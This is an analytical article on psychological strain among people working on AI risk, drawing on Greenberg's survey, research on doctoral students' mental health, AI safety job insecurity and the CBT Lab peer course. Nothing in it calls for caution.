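Spencer Greenberg, who runs the psychology website Clearer Thinking, has made one of the few attempts to measure how common distress is among people who work on AI risk. His team surveyed people working on existential risk, AI safety, animal welfare and effective altruism community building. He described the results in an interview with 80,000 Hours, which encourages people to choose careers tackling problems such as AI risk.

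The number of people who answered each question ranged from 60 to 110 because some questions were optional and some people dropped out. Rodriguez (2026), who conducted the interview that June, gives the total as about 80. Respondents were mostly between 25 and 45 and had typically worked in their field for less than ten years.

### What the respondents reported

The survey listed psychological problems and asked people which ones they had in connection with their work. The median respondent ticked six.

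| Problem | Share |
|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome (secretly fearing that one isn't good enough for the job) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Relationship difficulties | 28% |
| Fear of death, their own or other people's | 22% |

About half (52%) said such problems harmed their productivity at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Yet Greenberg says, without giving a figure, that very few seemed to have major depression or generalised anxiety disorder.

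The most common problems also occur in many other demanding jobs. Fear of death came last of these nine, and only about 9% mentioned it when asked to describe their difficulties in their own words. This is some evidence that most people in the field are not constantly terrified of extinction, although some of the 54% who ticked anxiety may have meant that fear. The figures also don't show how severe each problem was, and someone who thinks every day about their children dying may suffer far more than someone who checks email at midnight.

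A few respondents said the work had improved their mental health, and complained that the question about how hard it had been on them didn't offer that answer. Some had felt hopeless about the world's problems until they started working on one.

### What the survey leaves unclear

Even if the 80 people were a random sample, a figure like 60% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so the survey can't show whether imposter syndrome is really more common than guilt.

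The sample wasn't random, and people who are struggling may be more likely to answer a survey about it. If those who had considered cutting back or leaving were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, the true figure would be about 29%, not the reported 45%. A survey of people working in a field also misses those who have already burnt out and left, which biases the figure downward.

Greenberg reported the results for all causes together, so we can't tell whether the respondents who feel guilty work on AI or on another cause, such as factory farming. Without a control group from other professions, the survey also can't show whether any of these problems are unusually common.

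Greenberg reported no survey question about being disbelieved, which is the biggest gap for a worried researcher with sceptical colleagues. Therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risk had told Rodriguez that their clients feel isolated because friends, relatives and strangers think they are alarmist or in a cult. When she asked how often this came up in the survey, Greenberg gave the figures for loneliness and relationship difficulties, and added that only about 13% of respondents had raised either in their own words.

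Those figures are a poor substitute. A person who moves to a new city for a job in AI safety may be lonely even though everyone at work agrees with her, and a partner may accept that AI is dangerous but be tired of eating dinner alone. The survey also recruited people who work on these causes, many of whom presumably have colleagues who share their worries, so it probably reached few people like the self-doubting academic in Ivanov's *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety*.

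### The subject or the job

The results started an argument on the Effective Altruism Forum about what causes the strain. One commenter, zsolt kelly bene, compared the results with surveys of early-career academics and found similar problems. The commenter accepted that thinking about human extinction probably explains some of the strain, but called this explanation "flattering". A less glamorous explanation is that AI safety has the same long hours, competition for status and uncertain careers as other high-pressure research.

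Another commenter replied that academics are miserable because of bad pay, too many PhDs for the available posts and little job security. AI safety is comparatively well funded. If people in that field are just as strained without those pressures, the subject itself must be contributing to the strain.

That argument depends on two claims: that the levels of strain really are similar, and that jobs in AI safety really are more secure.

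There is plenty of research on mental health among academics. The largest review, *Prevalence and severity of mental health problems in early-career researchers* (Dreisoerner, Goetz and colleagues, 2026), combined data on 138,446 people, nearly all of them doctoral students. It found symptoms of depression two to three times as common as in the general population of the same age, and symptoms of anxiety three to five times as common. An earlier review, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of depression, anxiety, and suicidal ideation* (Satinsky, Kimura and colleagues, 2021), gave lower figures. Some individual studies give much higher ones, including *Mental Health Among Spanish Doctoral Students* and *Exploring relationships between self-compassion, impostor phenomenon, and mental health among doctoral students*.

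| Source | Who answered | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreisoerner and colleagues | early-career researchers | 29.8% | 29.7% |
| Satinsky and colleagues | doctoral students | 24% | 17% |
| *Mental Health Among Spanish Doctoral Students* | 1,265 students in Barcelona | 46.5% | 40.6% |
| *Exploring relationships between self-compassion, impostor phenomenon, and mental health among doctoral students* | 1,225 doctoral students | 57.3% | 33.8% |
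| Greenberg's survey | about 80 people working on AI risk and other causes | 29% | 54% |

The 29% in Greenberg's survey and the 29.8% in the largest review measure different things. Greenberg's respondents ticked "hopelessness or depression" on a list, while the academics in the review filled in standard questionnaires about their symptoms, and 29.8% scored above a cut-off. According to Satinsky and colleagues, such questionnaires flag roughly twice as many people as a clinical interview would.

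Greenberg's respondents were in better mental health than doctoral students if "very few" of them would have scored above the cut-offs used for the students. If he was applying a stricter standard, the two groups could be equally unwell. It is impossible to tell which is true without knowing how many people he meant by "very few" and what cut-off he used.

Depression rates among doctoral students alone range from 24% to 57%, so differences between surveys can easily hide a real difference between professions. The results depend heavily on how researchers find participants. Dreisoerner and colleagues converted the severity of all the symptoms they studied to a scale from 0 to 100, and the average was 36 in studies that used whoever was easy to recruit and about 19 in studies that took a random sample or included everyone. Some of that gap may come from other differences between the studies,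 but it is a strong reason not to take high figures from a small volunteer sample at face value.

The research on academics is more useful for showing that people can have most of the problems on Greenberg's list without fearing extinction. Among the 1,225 doctoral students, those who felt like impostors tended to be more anxious, depressed and lonely. *Personal, social and relational predictors of UK postgraduate researcher mental health problems* found more depression and anxiety among people who were perfectionists, felt lonely or worked longer hours. Even the share who had considered cutting back or leaving, 45%, doesn't stand out, since 30% to 50% of doctoral students actually drop out, for all sorts of reasons.

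*Psychological Outcomes and Research Engagement Among PhD Students* reports that doctoral students in biomedicine were more depressed and anxious than medical students. Medical students also work long hours, and they see people die, but they can be much more confident of getting a job at the end. The two groups differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that job insecurity affects mental health more than a grim subject does.

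### How secure jobs in AI safety are

To answer the claim that AI safety lacks academia's pressures, zsolt kelly bene collected figures on how people enter the field. One estimate put full-time jobs at AI safety organisations at about 1,100 in 2025. People who run training programmes expected 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowship places in 2026, many lasting three to five months or less. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because one person can hold several fellowships in a year and some are part-time, but temporary work is clearly a large part of the field.

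MATS, one of the best-known AI safety fellowships, accepted about 15% of applicants around 2024 and more recently between 4% and 7%. It also followed up 18 people five months after they finished an extended fellowship. Six were doing independent research, four were studying for doctorates, three worked at established organisations and three were unemployed.

About 80% of former MATS fellows stay in AI safety. The commenter suspects that many of them move from one temporary position to another, as postdoctoral researchers do, but with funding that lasts months instead of years. The evidence for this is weaker. Among 647 people who had completed one of nine fellowships, 21.5% had done another at some point, so most had not moved from one fellowship to the next. Some fellowships also pay well, which makes a gap between them easier to manage.

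These figures undermine the argument that strain in AI safety must come from the subject because the jobs are secure. They don't rule out the subject as a contributing cause, and it and job insecurity may make each other worse. Someone who expects powerful AI within five years has more reason to panic about three months without funding than a historian does. Fear of extinction also makes it harder to stop working, so much of the subject's harm may come through long hours.

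Researchers could separate the effects of job insecurity and worry about AI by surveying machine-learning researchers in secure and insecure jobs and asking how likely they think a catastrophe is. If burnout were equally common among worried and unworried people on short contracts, and much rarer in permanent jobs, insecurity would be the better explanation. If worried people were more burnt out in both kinds of job, worry about AI would contribute too. Researchers could also ask how many of each person's close colleagues take the risk seriously, which would provide some of the missing evidence on how being disbelieved affects people.

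### The comparison with climate scientists

Climate scientists may seem a better comparison than doctoral students in general, because their work is also about a threat to everyone. *knowing too much alone*, a 2026 post by a coach whose clients work in AI safety, draws the parallel using the idea of "pre-traumatic stress", which is distress about a terrible event that a person expects. Researchers first studied it in soldiers waiting to be deployed, and others later applied the idea to climate scientists, whose distress grew as the evidence accumulated. Few people around the scientists could listen without dismissing their fears or making them worse.

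The coach acknowledges that this is an analogy and doesn't know of any study that has looked for the same pattern in AI safety. Greenberg's results don't fit the analogy especially well, since far more of his respondents reported burnout than fear of death.

Climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that people are warming the planet, so they usually encounter disbelief outside work. A machine-learning researcher who worries about AI risk may encounter it from a colleague who knows the technology just as well. If both groups filled in the same questionnaire, worse results among AI researchers with sceptical colleagues would suggest that disagreement at work is itself harmful.

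### Why weighing the evidence may not help

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) is one of the most widely used treatments for anxiety. In a common exercise, the therapist asks the client to identify a worrying thought and list the evidence for and against it. Greenberg gives the example of someone who concludes that a friend no longer likes them because the friend hasn't answered a text. People often feel better after considering other explanations.

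Greenberg thinks this is "really unhelpful" for someone who fears existential risk. That person has probably spent years studying the evidence already and still finds the danger serious. A therapist who has never studied the subject can't point to much that the person has overlooked.

Greenberg is probably right about the general fear, although he offers no study that tested it. The exercise should still work for many of the other thoughts that trouble people in the field. A young researcher who is sure she was hired by mistake can compare that belief with what her manager says about her work. The exercise may even help with fear of extinction if she has become certain that it will happen, since Greenberg himself judges that the evidence doesn't justify such certainty.

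How much a therapist needs to know about AI risk is less clear. Like Ramaiz, the coach says that clients have to explain the subject before they can talk about their anxiety. The coach suggests finding helpers who already understand it. That would save time, but the coach sells this kind of help and admits that the clients may not be typical. A therapist who shares a client's fears could also miss when they become exaggerated.

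### Therapy and peer groups

Greenberg also asked survey respondents what had helped most. Relative to how many people had tried each option, respondents most often named therapy, medication, and talking to friends and family.

These are reasonable things to try, but the survey is weak evidence that they work. People usually start therapy when they feel worst, and many would have felt somewhat better a few months later without it. Those who found it useless may have forgotten it by the time they filled in the survey. There is good evidence from other groups of patients that therapy and medication work, and they probably work for people who study AI too.

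Getting people to seek treatment may be difficult. Satinsky and colleagues report that only about a quarter of doctoral students with mental health problems were receiving treatment. Barriers to treatment included lack of time, lack of money and fear of harming their careers.

Peer groups are cheaper, and the best-studied one in this community is the CBT Lab, an online course run by Rethink Wellbeing (2026). Participants meet for 90 minutes a week in small groups led by a trained volunteer, and practise techniques between sessions. The course lasts 12 weeks and takes four to five hours a week. It is free, but participants pay a deposit that they get back only if they attend at least eight of the nine sessions and complete the surveys.

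In *Effectiveness of “The CBT Lab”, a Guided Group-Based Self-Help Program*, Kuhlmeier, Bernecker and colleagues (2026) evaluated three years of the course with 218 participants from the effective altruism community. Mental health and productivity improved moderately in each year. On a depression questionnaire that runs from 0 to 24, average scores fell from 8.6–9.9 at the start to 6.2–7.3 at the end. Anxiety scores fell by one or two points, but the fall was statistically clear only in 2025.

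There was no control group, so nobody knows how the participants would have fared without the course. In the review by Dreisoerner and colleagues, early-career researchers averaged 7.0 on a slightly longer version of the same questionnaire. CBT Lab participants began well above that average and ended close to it. The drop could mean that the course worked, or that people signed up during a bad period and then returned to normal.

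Rethink Wellbeing acknowledges this problem and adds that its results look similar to those of comparable courses in randomised trials. This is mildly encouraging, but before-and-after changes in trials also include natural recovery, which is why trials have control groups.

In 2024 participants could choose between the standard course, a version with less guidance, and one based on Internal Family Systems, a therapy that treats inner conflict as a disagreement between parts of a person. Kuhlmeier and colleagues found no reliable difference in results between the three, although participants attended only 51% of sessions in the version with less guidance, compared with 81% in the standard course. Each group had only 37 to 57 people, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference. For that reason, and because participants chose their own format, the findings don't show that the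 sessions hardly matter.

For a better test, the organisers could put a random half of the applicants on a waiting list for 12 weeks and then compare the two halves. They could also report results separately for people who work on AI risk.

### Whether rest is worth it

Respondents mostly advised newcomers to work at a pace they could sustain for years, and to deal with poor sleep or falling motivation before it turned into burnout. Greenberg compares this to athletics, where even someone who cares only about winning the Olympics takes days off.

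People who think in terms of expected lives saved can find it hard to dismiss guilt about resting. If the 1,100 full-time workers in AI safety together reduce the risk of human extinction by one percentage point in a year, they save 80 million lives in expectation. If each person works 2,000 hours, four hours of one person's work saves about 145 lives, which can make a Saturday morning spent on a board game seem hard to justify. This reasoning may help explain why one respondent wrote that "no amount of work registers as enough".

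This calculation wrongly assumes that an extra hour is worth as much as an average one and has no effect on later hours. A researcher who works 60 hours a week and burns out after three years has worked about 9,000 hours. At 40 hours a week, she would pass that total after four and a half years and could keep working.

This reply is weaker for someone who expects the outcome to be settled within three years, since the faster worker would be ahead at that point. To be persuaded, she would need to believe that exhaustion makes her work worse even before then. It probably does, and half of Greenberg's respondents said their difficulties already hurt their productivity. But nobody has measured how much output AI safety researchers gain or lose by working longer hours.

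Greenberg's advice about following the news rests on a better-established idea, that people generally become less afraid of something when they face it and nothing bad happens. But Greenberg describes a friend who flies regularly and is still terrified, because he checks the weather constantly and cancels if it looks doubtful. The friend has learned that flying is safe only if he checks. Somebody who reads every new post about AI may likewise stay afraid without becoming any safer. Greenberg subscribes to a service that sends him one news story a day, and suggests that people who need to follow AI choose a few reliable sources and ignore the rest.

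In *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*, Scammell and DivineMango (2022) collected dozens of essays on how to cope with the danger, and they updated the list in 2023. Some writers advise accepting that humanity will probably lose and taking pride in trying. Others advise looking for a way to win despite poor odds, or stepping away from the subject until one has calmed down. Scammell and DivineMango warn that what works for one person may be bad for another. The essays describe what their writers found useful, which is not a test of whether the advice works.

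### Employers and friends

If insecure work causes much of the strain, changing the work may do more good than teaching each person to cope with it. zsolt kelly bene points out that the cost of individual support rises with each person who needs it, whereas changing how the field funds and hires people could help everyone at once. Longer grants would be an obvious first step. Academics have known about these problems for years, though, and academia still has them, which is discouraging.

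Managers may also affect how much strain people feel. *How is your thesis going?* reports that doctoral students with supportive supervisors and better work-life balance tend to have better mental health. The underlying studies are correlational, so good supervisors may protect their students, or students who are already well may get on better with their supervisors. But clear expectations and regular feedback take little effort, and organisations have good reasons to provide them even if they don't improve anyone's mood.

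Respondents also advised newcomers to keep friends outside the field. Greenberg, who lives in New York, was shocked to find social events in the San Francisco Bay Area where people talked only about AI. Friends outside the field offer a break from the subject, but they are also more likely to think the danger is exaggerated.

Greenberg suggests that researchers stop trying to convince friends and family who don't believe in the risk. A researcher can say that her work frightens her and that she has trouble sleeping, and a friend who doesn't believe in the risk can still sympathise. Rodriguez wasn't sure this would work with her own friends and family, some of whom she thought would just find her "kind of insane". The survey gives Greenberg's suggestion a little support, since people named talking to friends and family among the things that helped most often, but he didn't report whether those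 friends and relatives shared their fears.
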